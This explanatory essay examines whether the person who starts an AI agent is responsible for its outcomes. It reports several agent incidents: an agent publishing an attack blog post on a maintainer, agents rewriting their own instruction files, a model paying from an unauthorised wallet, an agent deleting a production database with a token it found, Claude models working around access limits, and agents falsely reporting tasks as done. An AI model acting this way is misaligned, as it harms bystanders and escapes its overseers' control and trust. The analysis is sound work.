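# Who Answers for a Long-Running or Self-Directed AI Agent? Testing the Rule That the Person Who Starts It Owns the Outcome

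## What does it mean to say that whoever starts an AI agent answers for what it does?

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that pursues a goal over many steps by choosing and using tools. It can search the web, edit files, send messages and spend money. OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies now sell agents to offices and households, and some of these agents keep working after the person who gave them a task has left. When an agent does damage, somebody has to explain it, put it right or pay for it. Many company policies and product contracts assign this responsibility to the initiator, the person who started the agent. Under this initiator rule, whoever starts an agent answers for every outcome of its run.

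In everyday use the rule gives the right answer, and hardly anyone notices it. *Getting started with loops*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a programmer asking Claude to create a like button for a website. Claude reads the existing code, makes the edit, runs the tests and returns the result, and the programmer checks the work and writes the next instruction. If the button turned out to be broken and customers complained, almost everyone would hold the programmer responsible, because the programmer asked for the button, checked it and put it on the site. It makes little difference that Claude wrote the code.

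That verdict depends mostly on the last step, though, when the programmer, who had also started the agent, accepted what it produced. A programmer who copied code from a stranger's website would answer for it on the same ground, without having started anything. The initiator rule is based only on who started the agent. This makes no difference when one person starts the agent and accepts its work within the hour, but it begins to matter when an agent acts on the world before anyone has checked its work.

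### How an agent runs

The core of an agent is a loop. A person states a goal. The language model processes the goal and any files or messages it can access, then produces a plan and a request to use a tool, for example to run a command or open a web page. Ordinary software around the model carries out the request and returns the result as text, from which the model generates the next step. Anthropic gives developers a similar description, in which Claude evaluates the prompt, calls tools, receives the results and repeats until the task is complete. So the person may write only the first instruction. Everything after it depends partly on what the tools return, which the person has not seen and could not have listed in advance.

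A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, so an agent on a long run needs some kind of memory. A University of Virginia course page describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, handles this. The agent writes notes for itself about build commands, debugging and the programmer's preferences. When the context window is about 92% full, the agent summarises the conversation and moves important information into plain text files. It then works from the summary instead of the full conversation in which the person gave their instructions.

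An agent's memory can also last across sessions, as it does in OpenAI's workspace agents, which the company introduced for teams in April 2026. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches workspace agents*, a team can put these agents on a schedule or connect them to the office messaging service Slack, where they pick up requests on their own. They run in the cloud while their users are away, and OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) recommends that a team build an agent once and then share it. If such an agent runs at six on a Monday morning because somebody set a schedule in the spring, the person who started that run may have forgotten that the agent exists.

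Agents can also start other agents. In the Virginia example, the human starts only the lead agent, which gives a search to one subagent and a review to another, then combines their results.

The newest consumer products combine several of these parts. In *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, Keverenge (2026) reported on "dots", personal agents that OpenAI launched in September 2026. Each has its own cloud computer and browser, can connect to more than 4,000 apps, and keeps working after its owner closes the chat.

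"Long-running" and "self-directed" both describe a dot, but they mean different things. An agent is long-running if it works for many steps or hours between human checks. It is self-directed if it takes on subgoals or whole tasks that nobody gave it. An agent that spends a weekend converting ten thousand files by a fixed recipe is long-running but hardly self-directed. If an owner asks an agent to find a free hour in the calendar and it cancels a dental appointment to make one, the agent is self-directed, though the run may have lasted only twenty seconds.

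OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a December 2026 announcement, presents self-direction as the selling point of dots, which "find ways to help before you ask". In one example, a dot detects that the price of a television its owner bought a few weeks ago has dropped by $300, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the owner approves. Nobody asked the dot to check, but the owner's approval comes just before the step that reaches the shop. Without that approval, the owner could fairly object that the request was never theirs. An owner who gave a clear instruction and then stopped watching has a different, and probably weaker, excuse.

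### What "answers for" can mean

Suppose an employee of a travel agency starts an AI agent to send customers their booking papers, and the agent sends one customer's passport scan to another. Whether the employee is to blame is a question of moral responsibility, and the answer depends on what they knew, what precautions they could have taken and what they chose to do. If the agent had done the same job for a year without a mistake and the employee had followed the training, it would be harsh to blame them.

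A separate question inside the agency is who has to report the leak, find out how it happened and change the procedure. This is organisational accountability. The agency can settle it beforehand by naming a manager for each agent, who is then responsible for these tasks even if they did nothing wrong. The customer wants compensation, which is a matter of legal liability. The claim will most likely be made against the agency, and it may succeed even if no individual there deserves blame, since the law sometimes imposes liability without fault.

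"You own what your agent does" can therefore be a sensible way for a firm to assign work and still be wrong about who deserves blame or who has to pay. Philosophers disagree about whether autonomous machines create a responsibility gap, a harm for which no human can fairly be blamed. A firm can make someone responsible for such a harm, and a court can hold someone liable for it, without settling that moral dispute.

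### The strong form and the weak form

People who invoke the initiator rule may mean one of two things. The strong form is that the initiator alone is responsible for every outcome of the run, so the responsible person is known in advance. The weak form is that some human or organisation is always responsible, which excludes only the result where everyone blames the machine and the victim receives nothing.

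OpenAI has endorsed something close to each form of the rule. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper the company published in 2023, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues proposed the weak form, that "at least one human entity" should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm an agentic AI system causes. A corporation counts as a human entity here, but an AI system on its own does not. "At least one" allows for several, and "direct" excludes wider effects such as job losses, which the white paper discusses separately. Shavit and colleagues argue from incentives. They want to ensure that somebody has a reason to take precautions, and they say little about who deserves blame.

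Shavit and colleagues' main example shows why they did not name a single responsible party. A user living outside Japan tells an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. The company that developed the model could have made it more reliable. The deployer, which built the product around the model, could have required explicit approval for every action. The user could have refused to let a system known for mistakes make purchases, and even the airline could have required a human's consent. Each of them can blame the others. In the worst case, Shavit and colleagues warn, responsibility falls on someone who could not reasonably have prevented the outcome.

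Under the strong form of the rule, the user would always pay for the ticket. The white paper defines the user as the party that starts the agent and gives it its goals, and treats the user as one of three main parties, alongside the model developer and the system deployer. Shavit and colleagues add that they do not offer these roles as a formula for dividing responsibility. A doctor who uses a diagnostic agent in a hospital may bear more of the responsibility. A company that makes a consumer app and markets it as a personal diagnostic tool should perhaps bear more of it than the user would.

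An overview of the law on AI agents by the law firm Baker McKenzie suggests that US law also leans towards the weak form. It concludes that accountability "generally runs to the humans and entities behind the agent", which can include many people. Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract does not lose its force merely because an "electronic agent" took part in making it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Courts have to work out when that is so. Some lawmakers, including California's, now bar defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but this doesn't determine which of the people involved is responsible.

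Rules on AI-assisted work are closer to the strong form. The Linux kernel project lets contributors use AI coding tools, but only a human may add the line that certifies a patch, and the human who submits the patch takes full responsibility for it. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), a clinician who uses ChatGPT for Healthcare should always verify its output and exercise independent professional judgment about the patient. Both rules place responsibility on the person who signs or decides, as in the like button case. They suit work that a person reviews before it has any effect.

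The terms for agents cover acts as well as finished work. In the version of 13 November 2026, OpenAI's section on dots and agentic features begins by stating that users decide what access, authority and instructions to give them. It then makes users answerable for the results: "You are responsible for actions they take and content they share on your behalf." Users must also provide oversight that fits the task, which includes setting limits and reviewing actions and communications. They are responsible for transactions made on their behalf, and must monitor their accounts and promptly report errors to the bank or payment provider. A separate section on connected apps makes users "solely responsible" for the actions they take with those apps. The section on dots omits "solely", so a lawyer might argue that responsibility there is not the user's alone. A lawyer might also question whether a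 purchase the user never wanted was made "on your behalf".

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) are broader still. They make the user responsible for "all Actions", which include software manipulation, data processing and system interactions. The user accepts this responsibility while acknowledging that the Actions may not "be error free or operate as you intended". As far as the law allows, Anthropic limits its total liability to a user to $100 or six months' payments, whichever is greater. The user also agrees to indemnify the company against claims that arise from using the service or its Actions.

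These clauses indicate what the companies want, but they are rather poor evidence of who is liable, because a contract only divides losses between the parties to it. A stranger whose files the agent deleted never agreed to the terms and can sue anyone the law allows, although an indemnity may then pass the cost back to the user. The clauses are even weaker evidence of who is to blame. OpenAI's terms also don't strictly contradict its white paper, which called for at least one answerable party, since the terms provide one.

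### Why the initiator?

There are decent reasons to hold the initiator responsible. They chose to use an agent when they could have done the job by hand or left it undone. They get the benefit, and it seems unfair for them to keep the gains and leave the losses to others. They can also stop the run. Finally, an account, login or payment card usually identifies the initiator, whereas experts may need months to trace a bad step to some feature of the model's training, if they can do it at all.

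Only the first of these has much to do with blame. The argument from benefit is about who should pay, and taken alone it supports sharing the loss, because the deployer and the developer also profit from the run. Shavit and colleagues point out that the deployer and the data centre operator can also halt an agent, and suggest that both could bear some of the responsibility for serious ongoing harm that they could have stopped. It helps the victim a great deal if the user is easy to find, but that doesn't make the user the right person to hold responsible. The user may also be hard to find, since someone whom an agent has defrauded may have no idea who is behind it. Shavit and colleagues therefore suggest giving each running agent an identifier that leads back to its user.

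All these reasons assume, first, that the initiator has control and can both see what the agent is doing in time and stop it. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* assured users that "you're always in control", because the system asks permission before consequential actions and the user can interrupt at any point. That is believable when somebody is watching, but harder to accept for an agent that people buy so that it can work while they are elsewhere. Frequent requests for permission do not fully solve the problem, since a user who has to approve many steps will approve each one quickly and with less thought, as Shavit and colleagues observe.

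As a counterpoint, they also suggest that if developers, deployers and users know they will answer for an agent even after humans have lost control of it, they have a reason to develop stronger methods of control. This seems right for developers and deployers, but an ordinary user can do little beyond picking a different product.

The next assumption is foreseeability, which means that a reasonable person could have expected this kind of harm. Shavit and colleagues note that rare errors compound over a long sequence of actions. For example, if each step independently has a 1% chance of error, the chance of at least one error in 100 steps is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Someone who starts a long run can therefore expect something to go wrong, but they might foresee a badly formatted report without foreseeing the loss of the customer database.

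The reasons also depend on the initiator having authorised the step, expressly or by implication. Instructions always leave gaps. For example, someone who asks an agent for help with a cake does not add that it should not empty their savings account. Shavit and colleagues recommend that developers build in common-sense defaults for these cases, such as assuming that users prefer to keep their money.

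Even clear permission from the person who starts an agent is sometimes not enough. Baker McKenzie describes a lawsuit by a large online marketplace against the developer of an AI browsing agent. The marketplace alleges that the agent used customers' accounts to enter password-protected parts of the site and disguised its activity as human browsing. The district court granted a preliminary injunction and rejected, at that stage, the argument that an agent necessarily has its user's authorisation to access a platform. The injunction is on hold pending an appeal.

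Finally, the rule depends on there being a single initiator whom everyone can identify. That is already doubtful for a shared workspace agent. One employee might build it, an administrator might connect it to the company's files, and a third person's Slack message might start a run.

### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

Even a simple chatbot can make the word "start" ambiguous. On 11 November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and the same day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. Asked about bereavement fares, a chatbot on the site replied that a customer who had already travelled could still apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline would not consider applications after travel. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets for a total of 1,630.36 Canadian dollars,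 applied for the lower fare within a week, and spent the winter exchanging emails with the airline, which would not pay.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including its chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was simply part of the website and that Air Canada had committed negligent misrepresentation by not taking reasonable care to make it accurate. He ordered the airline to pay $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

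The rule can't assign responsibility until someone decides what counts as starting an agent. Moffatt opened the conversation with Air Canada's chatbot and gave it its purpose, which makes Moffatt the user in the white paper's terms. If that counts as starting the chatbot, the strong form of the rule leaves the loss with Moffatt. But Air Canada put the chatbot on its site and set it running for anyone who came along, and if starting means that, the rule makes Air Canada responsible, which is what Rivers decided.

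Moffatt and the programmer with the like button both saw the output before relying on it. The programmer could test the button, but Moffatt had no reason to think that one part of the airline's website was accurate and another was not, and Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one against the other. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes a similar ruling by a German court against Google in June 2026. The court held the company liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users can check for themselves, even though users type in the searches.

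Schneier, a security expert, concludes from such cases that AI agents are agents of whoever deploys them and that the law should treat them that way. That may be a good principle, but *Moffatt* gives it little support. Rivers found the airline at fault for its own carelessness about its website and did not need to treat the chatbot as anybody's agent. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee spoke for the airline. Neither side seems to have offered evidence about what sort of system the chatbot was or who had designed and programmed it, as the law firm Lenczner Slaght (2024) noted. Air Canada also tried to rely on its contract terms but failed because it never produced them. A better-prepared airline might have produced them, or tried to pass some of the loss to the firm that built the chatbot, if there was one.

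Also, the chatbot only gave information, and Moffatt booked the flights. A customer today could send a shopping agent to the same website to ask about the fare and buy the tickets. Two automated systems would then be in the conversation, each with an initiator.

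## Does the person who started an agent still answer when it drifts over a long run?

The initiator rule assumes that the person who starts an agent controls it. On a long run, that control can weaken without anyone choosing to give it up, because agents drift, meaning their behaviour gradually departs from the original goal or from the limits their owner set. Drift differs from a sudden, unrequested step because an attentive owner might have noticed it early.

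### How long agents run, and who is watching

The best-known measure of how agents cope with long tasks is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the time horizon doubled every four months in METR's original results. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated these results in November with tasks that take humans far longer. They found that capabilities were still growing quickly but becoming harder to measure.

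In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic points out that METR's time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 describes how hard a task is for a human, not how long the model runs. METR's tests also involve no human interaction and no real consequences. The horizon values are rough as well. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error in the human times as large as the ordinary spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, though the doubling time would hardly change.

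This measure only partly helps an owner decide whether to leave an agent alone. At a 50% success rate, an agent working at the edge of its ability will fail as often as it succeeds, so failure on such a task is foreseeable. The measure covers tasks with checkable answers, so it gives little information on whether an agent in its twentieth hour will still respect a limit its owner stated in the first minute. That probably depends more on judgement, where models are weaker. Newsroom America reported that METR staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and found none of the results useful.

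In practice, people leave agents alone for much less than five hours at a time. Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was stopped by the user. The median was about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months. Only the longest stretches grew, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026 before falling slightly.

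Drift can still happen when an agent works in 45-second stretches, because one conversation can contain hundreds of them, and a user who types "go on" after each one isn't necessarily comparing the work with what they asked for that morning. The figures also may not be typical of all agents, since they come from interactive sessions, mostly in software. They don't cover an agent that starts on a schedule while its owner is asleep, and they are now almost a year old.

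Anthropic also found that people supervise differently as they gain experience. By default, Claude Code asks for approval before each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions of experience turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 did so in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used the tool around ten times. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

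That interpretation is reasonable, but it is also convenient for a company that sells agents. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Those are problems that users notice, and the data can't show how often an agent drifted and the user let it carry on.

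Some evidence suggests that people supervise agents less on complex tasks, where supervision matters most. Anthropic looked at tool calls by agents that other companies had built on its models, and found some form of human involvement in 87% of the calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. These figures are upper bounds, because Claude classified the calls and sometimes detected a human where there was none.

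### How an agent drifts

An agent can drift because it loses an instruction when its context window fills up. Suppose an owner tells an agent, "Tidy the shared drive, but ask me before you delete anything from before 2020." A few hours later, the agent has opened thousands of files and nearly filled the window, so it has to condense everything into a page or two. The summary includes the goal, the folder structure and the list of files still to sort. If it leaves out the restriction, the agent continues without it. The owner remembers giving the restriction and has no reason to repeat it.

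Software can reduce this risk. OpenClaw, a free program for running a personal agent on one's own machine, prompts the agent to save important information before the conversation is compressed (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, *Agents of Chaos*, 2026). The agent still decides what is important. A restriction is safer in one of OpenClaw's standing instruction files, which survive compression because the program inserts them into the context at every turn.

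But these files give an OpenClaw agent another way to drift, because it can edit them, including its own operating instructions. One of them, SOUL.md, describes the agent's personality, and the default version ends with an invitation to change it: "This file is yours to evolve." An edit to SOUL.md affects every later session, whereas a careless remark in a conversation may disappear at the next summary. If, after an argument, an agent adds a line about standing its ground, it starts the next argument with that line in its instructions and may then add something stronger. After a month of such edits, the owner might not recognise the file.

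Finally, an agent can drift even when it has lost no instructions and no files have been edited. A language model generates text that fits the text before it, and late in a long run most of that text is the agent's own output. A small departure from the goal then becomes part of the pattern that the next step continues.

In their *Technical Report* (2025) on goal drift, Arike and colleagues gave agents a goal in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, and then exposed them to competing objectives. Every model they tested drifted to some degree. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, in the hardest setting. As the context grew longer, agents became more likely to copy patterns, and this tendency correlated with drift.

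*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested agents told to maximise profits for a fictional hedge fund in a simulated stock market. Newer models did better than older ones and mostly kept to that goal, even under pressure to abandon it. But when the researchers gave the same models a history in which a weaker agent had already drifted, the stronger ones often continued the drift instead of correcting it. So an owner who replaces the model partway through a run, hoping for better behaviour, may find that the new one continues the old one's mistakes.

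It is less clear how far drift goes. Many people expect it to keep growing, because errors compound. But *Drift No More?*, a 2025 study of long conversations, found that it levelled off, and that reminding the model of its goal lowered the level. The explanation in the study is that each turn adds some divergence from the goal while some of the earlier divergence fades. A toy version with invented numbers shows how this works. Let d be the distance from the goal, and suppose that each turn keeps 80% of the existing distance and adds 2:

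d(next) = 0.8 × d + 2

Each turn, 20% of the existing distance fades and 2 is added. Starting from zero, the distance goes to 2, then 3.6, then 4.88, and approaches 10, where the amount that fades equals the amount added. If reminders halve the amount added, the limit drops to 5.

This is encouraging for anyone who supervises an agent, but it depends on the old divergence fading, and an edit to a standing instruction file doesn't fade. An agent can also stop drifting and settle into bad behavior, such as sending every customer a slightly rude email. These experiments also don't show how often agents drift in ordinary use, because the researchers built the pressures or the histories themselves.

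### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the Python charting library Matplotlib, rejected a code change from an agent named MJ Rathbun. The change replaced one function with a faster one, and the agent had measured a 36% speed-up. Shambaugh rejected it because the project had reserved the task for new human programmers to practice on.

The agent searched Shambaugh's past contributions, found that he had made similar speed improvements himself, and wrote and published a blog post accusing him of hypocrisy and gatekeeping. It then linked to the post under the rejected change. According to the agent's own log, *Two Hours of War* (2026), the whole episode took two hours, from submitting the code to the public dispute. The lessons listed in the log include "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back".

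The post had an effect. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series on his blog, The Shamblog, Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he had seen online took the agent's side. Nobody knew then who was running the agent. The operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack, and Shambaugh published their statement in a later instalment.

According to the statement, the operator set up the agent as a kind of social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. It ran on OpenClaw, in an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. The operator told it to find bugs, fix them and submit the fixes. They also told it to schedule its own reminders for nearly everything, including checking for mentions of itself and responding to them. They told it to blog often so they could read the blog instead of getting messages. They switched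 between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

The operator supervised the agent mostly through messages of five to ten words. When the agent reported that someone had commented on its code, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator says they didn't order the attack or read the post before it went up. After the agent reported that people were reacting badly, the operator wrote, "you should act more professional", and left it running. One sentence in the operator's published statement reads "I did tell it what to say", but the sentences around it suggest that the word "not" is missing.

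The operator also shared the agent's SOUL.md, which described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to stand down when it was right, to champion free speech, and not to be an asshole. It contained nothing about attacking people, and Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary it was. The operator didn't know when the lines about standing down and free speech had appeared, and mentioned that the agent had spent time on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

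Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without the operator's direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human did it all without an agent. In the first case, the operator might have written a combative SOUL.md, or the agent might have gradually made it combative through its own edits. Shambaugh thought the truth was somewhere in between. Some lines in the file have spelling mistakes that look human, and others read like a model wrote them.

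Shapira and colleagues give some reason to doubt that the agent was so independent. In the same month, they let twenty researchers interact with six OpenClaw agents for two weeks. These agents rarely took the initiative and kept asking for instructions, even when told to act on their own. Scheduled tasks often failed to run. But Shapira and colleagues saw no such initiative without explicit instructions for it, and Rathbun's operator reports giving those instructions. The rest of the account is hard to check because the operator is anonymous and Shambaugh had no record of the agent's activity beyond its public actions on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

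The operator's fault depends on which version is true. If they ordered the attack, they are responsible for it in the ordinary sense. If they wrote a combative personality for an agent that could publish anything, they were careless about a fairly predictable result. They have the best excuse if the agent wrote the worst lines of its instructions itself. Even then, they had chosen software that lets an agent rewrite its own instructions, given it a public blog, and told it not to ask.

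In *Acting with AI*, a paper on how the law of civil wrongs could handle such cases, Yao (2026) suggests classifying each stage of a run separately instead of the whole incident. At the start, Rathbun's operator set an objective and left the agent to work out the means, which Yao treats as a form of joint planning. What Yao calls autonomous drift begins when an agent changes its subgoals or takes unvetted steps without confirming them with the user, much like an employee who goes off on a personal errand. A court would then use the interaction log, the time-stamped record of instructions, approvals and tool calls, to find where the agent went beyond the work it had permission to do. For Rathbun, that point might be in the two hours after the rejection or at an edit to SOUL.md some days earlier, but nobody can tell without the full log.

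### Does responsibility fade as the run goes on?

An operator who starts an agent might argue that their share of responsibility should shrink as the run goes on, because people answer for outcomes that their choices explain. On this view, the operator's instruction explains nearly everything the agent does on the first step. By the two-thousandth step, most of the explanation lies in web pages the agent has read, summaries it has written and subgoals it has set for itself. The instruction still explains why the agent is running, but it no longer explains why the agent took one action rather than another.

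This is partly right. It would be odd to blame Rathbun's operator for the accusations in the post as though the operator had written them. If an agent's instructions survive only as a distorted summary, it also seems unfair to treat that summary as what the owner asked for.

The argument wrongly treats responsibility as a fixed amount that shrinks with distance. A camper who leaves a fire burning in a dry wood doesn't become less responsible as the wind carries it further, even though after an hour the wind explains the fire's path better than the match does, because that general kind of danger was the reason not to leave the fire. Some legal scholars similarly argue that AI failures are foreseeable as a class, even when nobody could have predicted the particular failure. Yao accepts that this may be enough to establish that somebody had a duty of care, but doubts that it can settle how to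 divide the blame between a user and a developer who both knew that agents sometimes fail.

A more direct reply is that the person who starts an agent keeps making choices after the start. Anyone who can stop the agent and leaves it running is choosing to let it run. The original instruction may explain less and less of what the agent does, but the decision to leave it unattended is always recent. Rathbun's operator is an unusually clear example because they were still in contact with the agent. When it brought comments to them, they told it to deal with the comments itself.

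This reply is strong, but it supports a narrower rule than the initiator rule. It makes the initiator responsible for poor supervision, so it covers only the harm that reasonable supervision would have prevented or cut short. If an owner checked sensibly and the agent still did damage between checks, the reply gives no reason to blame the owner. A rule that ignores fault might still make a company pay for that damage, but it would need a separate justification.

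It also assumes that the person knows the agent is running and can do something about it. Suppose an employee schedules an agent in the spring, then moves to another department in the summer and loses access to its settings. By autumn the firm, not the employee, is choosing to let the agent run, because the firm has kept the agent and its credentials active. Responsibility for supervision can therefore pass, over a long run, from the person who started the agent to whoever can now stop it, and an organisation should record the handover as it would for any other equipment.

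### What a duty to check would require

If the fault lies in leaving an agent unattended, the obvious remedy is to require its owner to check on it. That duty has to be more specific than "check regularly", because the right interval depends on how much damage the agent could do before the next check and whether anyone could undo it. OpenClaw, for example, wakes an agent every 30 minutes by default, or 48 times a day. If the owner checks once a day and drift is equally likely to begin at any moment, the agent will wake an average of 24 times after it starts to drift before the owner notices. That delay is tolerable if the agent is sorting photographs but reckless if it is trading shares.

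Regular checks, however frequent, would have prevented the attack on Shambaugh only by luck, since it took at most two hours. Asking the agent to wait for approval before publishing anything about a named person would have prevented it. Such approvals need not be frequent. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the tool calls in its sample were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If that share held for a single agent, approving every irreversible call in a run of 1,000 would take about eight approvals, few enough for someone to read each one properly. Regular checks would still have helped Shambaugh afterwards, because the post stayed online even after the agent had published an apology.

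The owner also has to compare the agent's work with the original instructions. Comparing it with yesterday's work will miss slow drift, because each day's change is small. The owner should also check for changes to the agent's instruction files, which are easy to spot if the software keeps old versions. SOUL.md includes an instruction to tell the user about any edits, but the agent may not follow it. In several cases that Shapira and colleagues documented, agents reported that they had finished a task when the state of the computer showed otherwise. Rathbun's operator did ask questions, such as "what code did you fix?", but the answers came from the agent the operator was supposed to be checking.

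Checking can also reduce drift, since reminding a model of its goal appears to bring it back on track. Once an agent has clearly gone wrong, though, a reminder may not be enough. For example, adding "You should act more professional" to a context full of a public feud looks like a weak correction. Models that were given a history in which an agent had already drifted often failed to recover, which suggests that the owner should restore the original files and start a fresh session.

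All this takes time and sometimes expertise. A programmer can test code, but in law or medicine it may take a lawyer or a doctor to see that an agent has drifted. Anthropic argues that regulators should not require humans to approve every action, and should ask whether people are in a position to monitor an agent and intervene. The company benefits from lighter rules, but its point seems sound. The point also applies to companies like Anthropic, because an owner can only monitor an agent and intervene if the product has a readable log, an alert when instruction files change and a stop button that works. If those are missing, whoever designed or deployed the agent is responsible for much of the failure to check.

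### The moral crumple zone

A duty to check can also become a way of choosing someone to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when a highly automated system fails, the nearest human can end up taking the blame, even if they had little control over the failure. She argued that this protects the system and the companies behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

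One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, so pilots who had little practice in flying by hand at high altitude suddenly had to do it in an emergency. They made serious mistakes, but they had missed the practice that might have prepared them because automation usually did that flying.

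Long-running agents invite the same arrangement, and contracts and company policies can create it without any law. OpenAI's terms require users to provide oversight that fits the task, while OpenAI sells agents that keep working after the user closes the chat. An employer can go further and name one night-shift worker as the human in charge of thirty agents. If an agent drifts and sends out confidential files, the employer already has someone to hold responsible and may see no need to ask why it expected one person to follow thirty logs. Having that worker report the leak and start the repairs may be sensible. Blaming them for it would be unfair, and making them pay would leave the employer with little reason to hire a second person or buy a better system.

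Someone is in a crumple zone unless they had the information to notice the drift, enough time to act on it and the power to stop the agent. The night-shift worker had the power but probably not the time. An office worker who starts a shared agent with one Slack message may have none of the three.

Rathbun's operator had all of them. The operator ran the machine, could read and change every file on it, and could have shut the agent down at any point in those six days. They had little control over the post itself, but that was because they had told the agent not to ask them.

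## Who answers when the agent takes a harmful step nobody asked for?

A duty to supervise doesn't help much when a single quick step causes all the harm. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted a small company's main database in nine seconds, and no sensible owner checks on an agent that often. An initiator whose agent drifted for days has to explain why they weren't watching, but one whose agent suddenly did something terrible can say they never asked for it and couldn't have known it would happen.

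This excuse makes two claims: that the person didn't authorise the step, and that they couldn't have foreseen it. Either can be true without the other. Someone who lends a car to a friend who always speeds hasn't authorised the speeding, but could have foreseen it.

### How a permitted goal leads to a forbidden step

An instruction to an agent usually states a goal but not how to reach it. The agent sets subgoals by working out what the goal requires, and when a step fails, it looks for another way to get the same result.

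*A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that in June OpenAI asked an internal research model to update a crypto trading app. To test the app on Sepolia, a practice version of the Ethereum network, the model had to pay fees in Sepolia's own tokens. It tried to get free tokens and failed, so it paid from a wallet it had no permission to use. The tokens had little real value, so the loss was small.

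Each subgoal in that run followed from the one before. To update the app, the model had to test it, testing required a fee, and paying the fee required tokens. Somebody else's wallet could supply the tokens, but it was off limits, and the goal did not include that limit. A human contractor would know not to use the wallet without being told. A language model has often learned the same limit from text about property and permission, but its tendency to respect the limit competes with its tendency to finish the task. Training may well strengthen the tendency to finish if it rewards finished work more reliably than it penalises improper ways of finishing.

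An agent that does this is still pursuing the goal it was given. When Anthropic assessed several incidents in which its models took harmful actions during cybersecurity exercises, it found that the models had been trying to solve the exercises throughout. Anthropic offered this as reassurance, and it is somewhat reassuring that the models weren't pursuing aims of their own. But it also means that reminding a model of its goal, which seems to help against drift, would do little here, because the models were already pursuing it.

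### A sponsorship, a database and a police tip

Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot at the World Economic Forum in Davos, or at least some meetings. The *New York Times* reported his story in March 2026, and Yao uses it as a test case. While Heyneman slept, the agent contacted people connected with the event and negotiated with a Swiss businessman. By morning it had agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. It didn't need access to his bank account to make this commitment, only the ability to send messages.

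Heyneman said he couldn't pay, and the organisers threatened to bar him from the event. He eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros, so he bore the loss, although he got to attend in return. The organisers lost a sponsor they had briefly thought they had.

The deleted database belonged to PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. Its founder, Crane, describes the incident, which happened on Friday 24 April, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. An agent in the coding tool Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes. It hit a mismatched credential and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. The volume held the production database, the live one that customers depended on. The deletion required an API token, which is a password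 for software, and the agent found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also worked for nearly everything else, including deletion.

On Saturday morning people arrived to collect their cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old, so he spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data, according to Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the provider's own account. PocketOS still lost the weekend, as did a number of small businesses that had never started an agent and had probably never heard of Railway.

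The remaining incidents happened inside Anthropic. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Claude models that ran commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in their own web tool. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that one of the servers belonged to a university and one of the databases to a state agency that charges for queries. Most of the incidents were what Anthropic calls "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping.

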